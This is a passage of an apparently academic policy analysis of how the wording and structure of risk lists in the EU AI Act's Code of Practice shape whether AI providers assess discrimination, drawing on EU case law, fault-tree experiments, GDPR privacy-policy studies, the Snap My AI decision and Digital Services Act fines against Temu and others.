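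Vague wording creates a different problem, because firms can appear to comply without changing what they do. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to US laws against discrimination at work, which did not define what an employer had to do. Many employers set up equal-opportunity offices, wrote policies and introduced complaints procedures. These structures showed that the employer took the law seriously but did not necessarily change whom it hired or promoted, a pattern known as symbolic compliance. Edelman also found that judges came to treat the structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so the employers' own idea of compliance gradually became part of the law.

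An AI provider could do something similar with a conditional risk. It could name discrimination in its safety framework, appoint someone responsible for it, run a well-known bias benchmark that its models have long passed, and conclude that the risk is not systemic. The AI Office would see each step in the documents it receives. If it accepted this from the first few providers, the others would soon learn that these steps were enough.

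Suppose that the AI Office could not tell paperwork from testing, and that paperwork cost a quarter as much. The provider with a penalty of 20 and a spread of 7, which did best by doing nothing, would then produce about 22 units of paperwork at a cost of roughly 5.5, reducing its chance of a penalty to 4%. Very vague wording would have led to a lot of visible compliance and no protection for job applicants.

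Precise wording reduces symbolic compliance but makes creative compliance easier, and vague wording does the reverse. Black recommends using detailed rules to give principles substance, and principles to stop firms from exploiting gaps between the rules. For discrimination, this could mean a published test with pairs of CVs and a general duty to look for patterns the test would miss.

### When principles work

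In principles-based regulation, a regulator relies mainly on broad statements of what firms should achieve. Julia Black, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, argues that the success of such regulation depends less on the wording than on the institutions around it. Her main example is the UK's financial regulator, whose approach lost much of its appeal in the financial crisis.

In her account, the regulator and firms need close contact based on mutual trust, and firms must want to do more than the minimum. The regulator must communicate its goals clearly and enforce its rules predictably. She adds that in the United States, the habit of going to court needs to be restrained.

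The AI Act meets these conditions in part. The AI Office's technical dialogues are the kind of close contact Black has in mind, and most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. But the Office's dissatisfaction with the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered suggests limited trust. Its goals are clear enough for cyberattacks but much less clear for discrimination. Its enforcement cannot yet be called predictable, because it has not made its first decision.

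Black describes several paradoxes of principles-based regulation, one of which agrees with Calfee and Craswell's model. Principles should let firms find their own ways to comply, but firms that do not know what the regulator will accept often become conservative and copy whatever looks safe. AI providers could likewise test for the four specified risks with the methods everyone else uses and spend little on finding new methods.

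Regulators can become cautious too, especially when politicians give little support to tough enforcement. A broad principle lets them act against harms nobody foresaw, but they may prefer cases they are sure to win.

A third paradox is that principles give a firm's compliance staff more influence if they are already strong, and overload them if they are not. Black notes that compliance was the least developed part of financial institutions' internal controls. Under the Code, a provider's own staff decide whether discrimination is a systemic risk, and they may have to tell colleagues shortly before a release that the model needs more testing. Whether they can do so depends on their standing in the company, which the wording of Appendix 1.1 cannot give them.

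## How the form of a list steers the people who use it

A provider's compliance staff usually start from a list when they decide which risks to examine. The form of the list matters as well as the wording of its entries, because readers infer from the form what to do about risks the list does not mention.

### Four forms of list

Suppose a guest brings a parrot to a campsite with a notice about animals. Whether the parrot may stay depends on which of four forms the notice takes, and the texts on systemic risk contain all four.

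| Form | Notice | The parrot | Example in the texts on systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | "No dogs or cats" | Allowed, however noisy | The four specified risks in Appendix 1.4 of the Code |
| Open | "No noisy animals, including dogs and cats" | Banned if it is noisy | The first list in Recital 110 |
| Ending in a catch-all | "No dogs, cats or other animals" | Banned, unless the notice means only animals like dogs and cats | The interests in Article 3(65), which end with society as a whole |
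| Two-level | "No dogs. The warden decides about other animals." | Up to the warden | The Code's specified and conditional risks |

In EU laws, "including", "such as" and "in particular" usually introduce an open list. A closed list is easy to apply but misses whatever its drafters did not foresee. Open lists and other forms catch more, but someone has to interpret the general words or make a decision.

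### When silence means exclusion

Lawyers often assume that a list excludes whatever it leaves out, as the guest with the parrot would on reading "No dogs or cats".

The Court of Justice does not let judges add to a closed list by analogy. In *Chacón Navas* (2006), a Spanish catering company had dismissed a woman while she was off sick. An EU directive bans discrimination at work on grounds of religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. The Court held that this list was exhaustive, so judges could not add sickness to it.

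The Court rejected a similar argument in a Dutch case, *Aannemersbedrijf P.K. Kraaijeveld BV e.a. v Gedeputeerde Staten van Zuid-Holland* (1996). The directive on environmental impact assessment requires authorities to study the effects of certain projects before approving them. Annex II lists types of project, including flood-relief works. It also mentions modifications to the larger projects in Annex I, but not to those in Annex II. The Dutch government and the Commission argued that the directive therefore did not cover modifications to Annex II projects, although the Commission accepted that a very large one could count as a new project. The Court held that the omission did not justify this conclusion, because works with significant effects could then escape assessment, and that the directive covered strengthening an existing dyke.

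A difference between the two directives may explain these results. In the employment directive, the list defines what is illegal. The environmental directive has a general test, whether a project is "likely to have significant effects on the environment", and its lists help authorities apply it. The AI Act is closer to the environmental directive, because Article 55 covers systemic risks in general and Article 3(65) contains the test for them. A provider therefore has little basis for treating discrimination as excluded just because Appendix 1.4 does not mention it.

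### When examples limit general words

Lawyers also tend to read general words in light of the examples beside them. A guest with a goldfish might argue that "dogs, cats or other animals" covers only animals that can run around the campsite.

EU air passenger law shows how the Court of Justice uses this method. Airlines owe compensation for many cancelled flights, but not if "extraordinary circumstances" caused the cancellation. A recital gives examples, including bad weather, security risks and strikes. In *Wallentin-Hermann* (2008), Alitalia cancelled a flight because of an engine fault. The Court held that a technical fault counts only if, like the events in the recital, it is not a normal part of running an airline and is beyond the airline's control. In *McDonagh* (2013), the Court accepted the closure of airspace after a volcanic eruption, although the recital does not mention volcanoes.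 The examples helped the Court decide what an unlisted event must have in common with them.

Recital 110 lists major accidents alongside threats to democratic processes and discriminatory content, and it is hard to find a feature they all share. The best candidate is perhaps large-scale harm to the public, which could also cover risks that the recital omits.

Most of the Code's four specified risks could lead to sudden catastrophe, so a provider that had these four in mind might conclude that only a catastrophe can be a systemic risk. The Code gives this reading little support, because Appendix 1.1 includes discrimination among its examples. A provider that made this mistake might then leave out a bias that denies each of 10,000 applicants an interview.

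The Court does not always let neighbouring words narrow a term. In *Kraaijeveld*, the Dutch government argued that "canalization and flood-relief works" meant works that regulate the flow of water, whereas a dyke only holds water back. The Court compared the language versions and found that the English and Finnish texts mentioned floods, while most of the others referred only to canals and the regulation of rivers. It therefore relied on the directive's broad purpose and held that the term covered dykes. The AI Act has 24 equally authentic language versions, so similar disputes could arise over its terms.

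### What people do with an incomplete list

Courts can correct a narrow reading years later, but the people who compile a risk assessment have to notice what is missing at the time. Psychologists have used fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to trace a failure to its possible causes, to test how well people notice omissions.

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe experiments they published in 1978. They asked college students to think of 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to estimate how many delays had each cause. One group of 93 students saw a tree diagram with six named causes (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh category, "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw versions with three of the named causes removed. The instructions warned all the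 students that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

Students who noticed that causes were missing should have added the share of those causes to "all other problems". With the full tree, students attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief together, and 7.8% to other problems. When the tree left out those three causes, the share of other problems should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%.

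| Who saw the shortened tree | Causes removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share that would have made up for the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition system, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition system, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students gave most of the missing share to the causes still listed. In a second study, the researchers found the same pattern, and people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures were less likely overall. If the same happened in a company, a short list of risks could make its staff underestimate both the unlisted risks and the total danger.

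The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. The mechanics did slightly better, moving about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with about 16% for the students who saw the same tree. But the groups were small, with only 13 mechanics in the comparison group that saw the full tree.

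### Why people overlook what is missing

There are at least three possible explanations. People may judge a cause by how easily it comes to mind, which psychologists call availability. The categories may also be ambiguous, so somebody who thinks of a worn starter motor may count it as a battery problem if the tree has no better place for it. Or people may trust the designer of the tree and assume that anything missing is unimportant.

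Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed how people came up with causes and sorted them into categories. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to such estimates and that ambiguity added to the problem when designers could not remove it. Credibility explained none of the effect. That finding may not carry over to the Code, since a list that the European Commission has endorsed has an authority that a diagram in a psychology experiment lacks.

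These explanations call for different remedies. If availability is the problem, a provider could ask its staff to write down possible risks before they see the official list. If ambiguity is the problem, the staff need clearer categories, because someone might count biased rankings as "harmful manipulation" and wrongly believe the company already covers them.

Asking people to think of more risks could also backfire. In an experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who had to list many reasons for a fault gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had to list few. The longer task felt harder, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. In further experiments, this happened with people who knew little about the subject, while people who knew more relied on the causes they remembered. They were also less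 biased in general, though they still did not fully correct for the missing causes. A provider should therefore get more from asking a specialist in employment discrimination than from asking its security engineers for ten more risks.

### From individuals to organisations

The students in these experiments estimated shares from what they knew about cars, whereas an AI provider has months, incident databases and staff with different kinds of expertise. The students were also dividing up 100 failures, while a provider has to decide what to investigate. The Code names discrimination in Appendix 1.1, so the closest counterpart to a missing branch is a risk that no text names.

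On the other hand, organisations can reinforce a list in ways that individuals cannot. A provider may set up one team for biological weapons and another for cyberattacks because the Code requires it to assess those risks. Each team then produces test results, which make its risk easier to think of the next time someone reviews the list. Nobody produces comparable results for a risk without a team. This extension of the availability explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. The US securities regulator removed example risks from one of its disclosure rules because of a related worry.

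Time and money do not guarantee a complete analysis either. Slovic and colleagues cite the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a multimillion-dollar analysis of the chance of a core melt in American nuclear reactors. A later review committee was certain that the study had understated its margins of error. Slovic and colleagues also describe a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the designers had not kept the electrical cables apart. These examples show that well-funded experts can miss things, but not how often, because the researchers chose them as failures.

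### A binding two-level list

The best comparison in EU law for organisations that work under a two-level list is the directive on environmental impact assessment, which dates from 1985. Article 4 of its current version, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2011), always requires an assessment for projects in Annex I, such as motorways, nuclear facilities and large chemical plants. For projects in Annex II, such as smaller industrial sites and urban developments, each member state decides whether an assessment is necessary by examining projects one by one, setting thresholds or criteria, or combining the two. This decision is called screening.

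In *Kraaijeveld*, the Court of Justice had to decide how much freedom this leaves. The Kraaijeveld company did construction work on waterways, and a plan to reinforce a dyke would have cut off its access to them. The authorities had not carried out an assessment, because Dutch law required one only for dykes at least 5 km long with a cross-section of at least 250 square metres. According to the company and the Commission, no river dyke project was that big.

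The Commission also argued that a state must examine every project individually, even if it has set a threshold. The Court disagreed because that would make thresholds pointless. But it held that a state exceeds its discretion if its threshold in practice exempts all dyke projects in advance, unless those projects, taken as a whole, are unlikely to have significant effects. The general duty to assess projects with significant effects limits a state's power to screen them out.

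In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the Court of Justice went further. Ireland required assessments for new forests over 70 hectares, peat extraction over 50 hectares and land reclamation over 100 hectares. The directive refers to projects likely to have significant effects because of, among other things, their "nature, size or location", but Ireland had considered only size. The Court pointed out that even a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place. For example, planting trees on an active blanket bog destroys the bog.

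Ireland had also failed to stop developers from splitting projects. Several developers could each plant just under 70 hectares next to one another without any assessment. In the Burren, an area of limestone pavement in the west of Ireland, a survey had found 59 recently reclaimed sites covering 256 hectares, none of which had been assessed. Ireland did not deny that no peat extraction project had ever been assessed.

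Two other parts of the judgment are relevant to the dispute over the Code. Ireland argued that it didn't need to assess projects in sensitive areas because other environmental laws protected those areas. The Court rejected this because the directive didn't exclude such areas. The chairs of the Code's drafting groups similarly argued that other legislation was a better way to address discrimination. The Commission also didn't have to wait for environmental damage to win its case, because the defect was in the wording of the Irish law.

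The Commission lost on sheep farming, however. It showed that the number of sheep had grown without restraint, which might harm the environment, but not that sheep farming as practised in Ireland was a "project" as the directive defines the term, so the duty to assess did not apply. An AI provider could similarly argue that it need not assess a harmful bias that is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

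If a state sets an unlawful threshold, the national authorities must still examine whether the individual project is likely to have significant effects and, if so, carry out an assessment (*Salzburger Flughafen GmbH v Umweltsenat*, WLR Daily, 2013).

By analogy, a provider could use a quick test to set discrimination aside for some models, but a test that no model could fail would be hard to defend. The test also shouldn't depend on a single number, such as the average gap in scores between groups. A small gap may matter little in a tool that suggests recipes but a lot in one that ranks job applicants, just as a few hectares of trees matter more on a bog than elsewhere. The analogy has limits, because these cases concern how states must implement a directive. A construction firm can't normally decide for itself that its Annex II project needs no assessment, whereas under the Code the provider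 does its own screening.

### How much screening varies

Member states have applied the same two annexes very differently. The most recent figures come from the European Commission's *Collection of information and data* (2024), in which three consultancies studied the directive using reports from all 27 states.

Between 2017 and 2022, Germany carried out an average of 272 assessments a year and Greece 1,317. Germany has about eight times as many people, so Greece carried out nearly 40 times as many per head. Austria reported only 13 for the whole of 2021. The study attributes such differences partly to screening: which types of project a state screens, whether it uses thresholds or individual examination, and how much weight it gives to each criterion. But it does not separate these causes from others, such as how many projects developers propose. Some data are also incomplete. Italy's figures,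 for instance, cover only 12 of 21 regions.

An earlier Commission report, which EU Monitor reproduces, described how a project could need an assessment automatically in one state, while a project of the same type and size in another needed one only if the authorities decided so after screening. *A critical appraisal of EIA screening practice in EU Member States* (Pinho, McCallum and Cruz, 2010) also found significant differences in both the rules and the practice, despite the directive's common approach. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on speeding-up environmental assessments* (December 2025) called for a common procedure, partly because differing procedures reduce legal certainty for developers.

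A conditional list can still lead to many assessments when public authorities do the screening. Among the states with comparable data, about 82% of all assessments were for conditional (Annex II) projects and 18% were for Annex I projects. This is partly because there are far more small projects than large ones, so the figure does not measure how likely an Annex II project is to be assessed.

AI providers are likely to vary at least as much as member states, because each screens its own models and has a commercial interest in the result. But they have a single supervisor, the AI Office, which could compare their decisions more easily than the Commission can compare those of 27 governments.

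## Evidence from data protection and online platform law

Under the environmental directive, public authorities screen other people's projects. The GDPR and the Digital Services Act (DSA), like the AI Act, leave companies to assess the risks they cause. Regulators have enforced the GDPR and the DSA long enough for us to see how companies respond.

A company may neglect a risk because the law mentions it only in a recital, because the wording is too vague to follow, or because nobody is likely to check. Most evidence does not separate the effects of placement, wording and enforcement, but one study of privacy policies largely isolates the effect of wording.

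### A precise duty and a vague duty in one law

*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, describes the GDPR as a mix of principles, rules and methods. For privacy policies, Articles 13 and 14 set a rule by listing what a company must disclose, such as its legal basis for using people's data. Article 12(1) sets a standard by requiring these disclosures to be in "clear and plain language". Anyone can check whether a policy states a legal basis, but the GDPR has no test for plain language.

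Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2024), in *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability*, compared how German firms responded to the two duties. They collected 585,329 privacy policies from the Internet Archive that 75,683 firms had posted between 2014 and mid-2021. About 62% of the firms had fewer than ten employees. Each firm had at least one policy from before 25 May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, and one from after.

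To measure disclosure, they used a statistical model to sort paragraphs into 50 topics and counted the topics in each policy. They also counted words, giving more weight to words on topics typical of the information that Articles 13 and 14 require.

To measure clarity, they used two readability scores. One is the German version of the Flesch Reading Ease score:

180 − (average words per sentence) − 58.5 × (average syllables per word).

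A higher score means an easier text. A policy with 20 words per sentence and 2.1 syllables per word scores about 37, close to the sample's average of 36. Shortening the sentences to 12 words would raise the score to 45. The other score, the LIW, combines sentence length with the share of long words. A lower LIW means an easier text. Ganglmair and colleagues chose the LIW because it best matched about 4,000 human judgments of which of two excerpts was easier to read.

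| Duty | Measure | Change after the GDPR began to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the listed items | Number of topics | Up about 63% |
| Disclose the listed items | Weighted number of words | Up about 118% |
| Use clear language | German Flesch score | About 4% worse |
| Use clear language | LIW | About 0.4% better |

Ganglmair and colleagues report the two increases in disclosure as roughly 50% and 80%. These figures are coefficients from a regression on logarithms, which understate large increases when read as percentages, so the table shows the converted values.

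The firms responded to the precise duty. Disclosure jumped in the same quarter that the GDPR began to apply, so a gradual trend is unlikely to explain it. The changes in clarity were far smaller, and the two scores moved in opposite directions. In a companion paper, Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2025) conclude that the GDPR made policies less readable on average.

Placement cannot explain the difference, because both duties are in binding articles and carry the same maximum fine. Wording probably can explain it. However, the precise duty may itself have made the vague one harder to meet, because firms had to add passages on subjects that are hard to write about simply, such as the right to data portability.

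Longer privacy policies are not necessarily lawful. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on internet privacy law, cites early estimates that up to a third of large companies' policies broke the GDPR's requirements, and a later estimate as high as 97%. Ganglmair and colleagues measured how much firms wrote about the relevant subjects, but not whether the policies complied with the law.

### Why firms neglect the duty that is harder to check

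Calfee and Craswell's model has one uncertain threshold. Ganglmair and colleagues instead model a firm that faces two duties and a regulator that is better at detecting breaches of one of them.

Suppose that a firm's privacy policy must disclose certain items and use clear language. The policy is worth 100 to the firm, and meeting each duty costs 40. A regulator checks both duties, but it notices missing items 90% of the time and unclear language only 60% of the time. If it finds a breach, the firm is left with nothing. A firm that meets both duties keeps 20. A firm that discloses the items but ignores clarity keeps 60 if it escapes detection, which happens 40% of the time, so it does better on average, with an expected 24. If the regulator noticed unclear language 90% of the time, ignoring clarity would be worth only 6, and the firm would meet both duties.

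If the regulator can check only one duty per firm, its best strategy in the model is to choose at random and check clarity 60% of the time, because clarity checks are less likely to find a breach. If it always checked disclosure because that is easier, every firm would ignore clarity. Under the best strategy, firms meet one duty or the other, and they choose disclosure 60% of the time.

This suggests that the AI Office, with its small evaluation unit, should not concentrate on the risks that are easiest to test. If it examined only the four specified risks, signatories would have little reason to do careful work on discrimination.

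### What regulators' attention changed

In Germany, 16 state authorities enforce the GDPR against firms in their own states, and in 2018 their budgets ranged from about 5 to 44 euros per firm. Ganglmair and colleagues used these differences to test whether better-funded regulators get better compliance.

The authorities' budgets had no detectable effect on disclosure. Readability, as measured by the Flesch score, fell slightly less for firms in states with better-funded authorities. The estimates imply a drop of about 4.1% in a state that spent 5 euros per firm and about 3.3% in one that spent 44. This result is only weakly significant, and budgets had no significant effect on the LIW.

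The researchers also compared industries, using the UK privacy regulator's pre-GDPR cases as a sign of which ones regulators watch most closely.

| Past enforcement in the industry | Change in German Flesch score | Change in LIW (a fall is an improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.5% | −0.3% |
| Low | −4.3% | −0.4% |
| Medium | −4.8% | −0.3% |
| High | −3.2% | −0.5% |

Firms in the most closely watched industries did best on both scores, but there is no steady improvement from one row to the next.

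The enforcement findings also help to rule out other explanations for why firms neglected clarity. If clear writing were too expensive, or if the scores failed to capture clarity, firms in different states should have responded alike, since they all write in German under the same law. The differences between states and industries suggest that firms respond to the chance of a check, but these differences are so small that a larger enforcement budget alone would not have made the policies clear.

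### Which activities require an impact assessment

The GDPR also requires companies to assess risks before using personal data in certain ways. The rules on these data protection impact assessments are spread over several texts, like the rules on systemic risks.

| Text | Content | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Article 35(1) | Requires an assessment if the use of data is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms | Binding |
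| Article 35(3) | Names three cases that always require one: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions, large-scale use of sensitive data, and large-scale monitoring of public places | Binding |
| Lists under Article 35(4) | Name further activities that require one, as chosen by each national authority | An article requires authorities to publish them |
| Recital 75 | Gives examples of harm, including discrimination, identity theft, financial loss and damage to reputation | Not binding |
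| Guidelines of 2017 | Give nine criteria for recognising a high risk | Not binding |

The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, wrote the guidelines. The nine criteria are:

- scoring or evaluating people
- automated decisions with serious effects
- systematic monitoring
- sensitive data
- large scale
- combining datasets
- vulnerable people
- new technology
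- preventing people from using a right or a service

In most cases, an activity that meets two of them needs an assessment.

Like the Code, Article 35 lists cases that always require an assessment and sets an open test for everything else. But the cases in Article 35(3) are activities, whereas the Code's specified risks are harms. A company knows whether it is filming a public square, but it may not know whether its model could help someone build a weapon. A list of activities is therefore easier to apply before anyone has studied the risks.

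A company that uses software to rank job applicants would almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment, because it scores people, uses new technology, and may decide who gets an interview based on the ranking. However, the binding text does not specify which harms to consider. Article 35(7) of the GDPR requires "an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms" of the people concerned, and discrimination appears by name only in Recital 75, just as it appears in Recital 110 of the AI Act.

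Companies do not have to publish their impact assessments, and they must consult the regulator only if a high risk remains, so outsiders can't easily count the assessments or see which harms they cover. A company that omits a compulsory assessment can face a fine of up to 10 million euros or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is half the maximum fine for breaching the duties on privacy policies.

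Regulators have begun to apply the duty to AI. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports that the Irish data protection authority opened an inquiry into whether Google had met any obligation to carry out an assessment before it used personal data to develop its language model PaLM 2. The inquiry concerns the developer of a general-purpose model, whereas a British case about a chatbot concerned a company that had built its product on another developer's model.

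### Snap's five assessments

Snap runs Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers. In January 2023 it began to consider adding a chatbot. On 27 February it launched My AI, which uses OpenAI's models, for paying subscribers, and all UK users got it on 19 April. The UK kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, so Snap needed an impact assessment.

Snap's first assessment of the chatbot was dated three days before the launch, and Snap had revised it three times by 26 May 2023. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asked informally to see the assessment in May. Snap declined at first, saying it was a "live document", and the ICO then used its formal powers. In October the ICO provisionally found all four versions inadequate. It proposed to stop Snap from using UK users' data for the chatbot until Snap produced an adequate assessment. Snap submitted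 a fifth version on 22 November.

The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) compares the versions in detail.

| Required content | First four versions, as the ICO provisionally found | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the data use | Did not adequately explain how Snap used personal data for advertising | Described each step, including what OpenAI received |
| Necessity and proportionality | Did not consider how generative AI changed the data that users shared | Compared the chatbot with ordinary online search |
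| Risks | Gave one-word ratings without reasons | Explained the likelihood and severity of seven risks |
| Safeguards | Did not address the added risks to users aged 13 to 17 | Set out general and child-specific safeguards, and the alternatives Snap had rejected |

The first of the seven risks in the fifth version of Snap's assessment is that the chatbot may give biased, inappropriate, harmful or misleading answers. An assessment can therefore cover discrimination by a chatbot even though the law names discrimination only in a recital. This is weak evidence about the effect of placement, because Snap wrote that version under threat of a ban.

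The case is better evidence about enforcement. Between the fourth version of Snap's assessment in May and the fifth in November, the ICO told Snap what was missing, while Article 35 stayed the same. The vague "high risk" test had led Snap to produce a superficial assessment rather than skip it.

Few people at Snap seem to have read the early versions closely. All four recorded a high remaining risk to teenagers, which would have required Snap to consult the ICO before the launch. Snap explained that its staff had judged the risk to be medium, but that someone had entered the wrong rating and the team had copied it from version to version without noticing. The ICO accepted this explanation, which a senior executive had supported in a witness statement, but noted the contrast with the "rigorous" process that Snap described.

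The ICO's guidance also mattered, although it is not binding. The ICO assessed the fifth version against it, and Snap had used the guidance's matrix for rating risks. A vague article can become fairly workable once the regulator publishes a method and shows that it will apply that method. The ICO also interpreted "rights and freedoms" to cover human rights in general, not just privacy. It relied on the articles and on Recital 2, so a recital helped widen what a company must consider.

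The ICO approved only the assessment, not Snap's conclusions. Snap had concluded, for example, that users would probably be more cautious about what they told My AI than what they typed into a search engine. The ICO made no finding on whether this was reasonable, but counted the discussion as evidence that Snap had considered the question. The courts apply a similarly modest test. In a case about police use of facial recognition, the High Court held that an organisation must "exercise reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration".

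An AI provider could satisfy a regulator of this kind with a careful, well-documented argument that discrimination is not a systemic risk, even if the argument was wrong. This would still be better than a one-word rating, because others could examine the reasons. The ICO told the industry in *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) to deal with the data protection risks of generative AI before releasing products. It did not fine Snap, which had kept its chatbot running throughout.

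### Vague risks in a binding article

The DSA takes the opposite approach to placement. Article 34(1) itself lists the systemic risks that the largest platforms and search engines must assess every year:

- the dissemination of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including non-discrimination and media pluralism
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
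- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

This list is binding but as loosely worded as anything in Recital 110. Hacker and colleagues summarise academic criticism that the DSA has no core definition of systemic risk, so platforms and regulators negotiate its meaning. It is also unclear which system a platform has to assess, since the risk may come from the whole service, one recommendation algorithm or the advertising system. Researchers from different disciplines can reach incompatible conclusions about the same risk, with no principled way to choose between them. Hacker and colleagues still think the DSA identifies systemic risks better than the AI Act does.

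Under the DSA, platforms also have to undergo independent audits. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the maximum for model providers under the AI Act.

### What was wrong with the platforms' assessments

In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, 120 million euros against the social network X, over misleading design and transparency rather than risk assessment. These breaches were relatively easy to prove, so the order of the first two fines fits Ganglmair and colleagues' assumption that regulators start with what they can check.

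The second fine concerned a risk assessment. On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu 200 million euros, the largest DSA fine so far, according to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*. Temu said it disagreed with the decision.

Temu assessed the right risk, the sale of illegal products, but did so inadequately, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Its 2024 assessment relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about Temu's own service. The assessment seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal goods and did not properly examine whether Temu's recommendations and influencer promotions spread them further.

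The Commission had a testing organisation buy products on Temu anonymously. A very high share of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could choke a child. The Commission could then judge whether Temu had assessed the risk "diligently", a vague standard, by comparing Temu's estimate with the test results. Tests with paired CVs could allow the same kind of comparison for discrimination.

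The case also led to a more specific duty. Under an action plan the Commission accepted in October 2026, Temu will analyse the risks of its own platform and use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures work (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026). The process was slow, as the Commission issued its decision 19 months after opening proceedings in October 2024.

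The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* reports a separate preliminary finding about Temu's measures against illegal products, not its assessment of them.

Other cases are still undecided. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta identified this risk in its assessments, but the risk remained largely unchanged over its first four annual reports. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not properly assess how likely or severe the scams were, or examine tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated images of public figures who appear to have made money from an investment.

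The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), an overview by a campaign group, covers two cases about children.

| Risk | Company | Criticism of the assessment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal products | Temu | Too general, underestimated the risk, and neglected the platform's own design | Fine |
| Scam advertisements | Meta | Did not properly assess severity, probability or known tactics | Preliminary finding |
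| Children under 13 using Facebook and Instagram | Meta | "Incomplete and arbitrary", with too little attention to outside evidence | Preliminary finding |
| Children's access to pornography | Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos | Inadequate, alongside age checks that relied on users' own declarations | Preliminary finding |

In all four cases, the companies had done assessments, which the Commission criticised. This is some support for putting risks in a binding article, which gives companies little excuse for having no assessment at all. But placement did not make the assessments good, and the Commission used tests, outside research and complaints to show their flaws. The cases are also not a representative sample of platforms' work, since a regulator looks for failures.

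None of the four cases concerns discrimination, elections or media pluralism, although Article 34 covers all three. Protecting children is a political priority for the Commission, and unsafe chargers and underage users are easier to count than damage to public debate. Wording may therefore determine which risks a regulator pursues, even if the article requires platforms to assess all of them.

Outside researchers could fill part of this gap. Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request data from platforms to study systemic risks. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI-generated search summaries reduce visits to news sites and so harm media pluralism. Article 55 of the AI Act gives researchers no comparable right to data from model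 providers.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. Schumacher (2026), in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, calls this the first time the DSA has covered an AI chatbot. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, far above the threshold of 45 million a month. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing risks to fundamental rights.

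OpenAI will face two differently worded duties for the same type of harm. Under the AI Act, it can argue that a harm is not specific to its models because older technology caused it too. That argument is irrelevant under Article 34 of the DSA, which requires a search engine to assess its negative effects on non-discrimination in either case.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the duty covers. Many conversations involve no web search, and the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine, who advise organisations on technology policy, think the chat function could arguably count as one of the search engine's "related systems", which Article 34 also covers. They add that OpenAI will have to consider its advertising, because shortly before the designation it announced that companies could place ads in ChatGPT across Europe.

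Recital 118 of the AI Act suggests that where a model is built into a very large platform or search engine, its provider should be presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. OpenAI might use this to argue that its DSA assessment is enough for the model inside ChatGPT. A recital cannot remove the duty in Article 55, but it could influence how the Commission enforces that duty.

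The DSA would not help the rejected applicants in the recruitment example. They deal only with recruitment software built on the model, and the Commission designated ChatGPT, not the models OpenAI sells to other companies. If OpenAI's assessment covers biased answers in ChatGPT, a regulator could still use it as evidence that OpenAI knew its models might discriminate.

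## Evidence from financial regulation

Financial regulators have required firms to identify their own risks for much longer than data protection authorities have. They have tried a list of examples, fixed formulas, non-binding guidance and broad principles, and each approach has affected firms differently.

### Deleting the examples from a disclosure rule

Public companies in the United States must describe their risks to investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued its first guidance on these "risk factors" in 1964 for companies offering shares, and extended the requirement to annual reports in 2005. For 55 years, the guidance gave the same five examples of what might make an investment risky: a company's lack of an operating history, its lack of recent profits, its financial position, its line of business, and the lack of a market for its shares.

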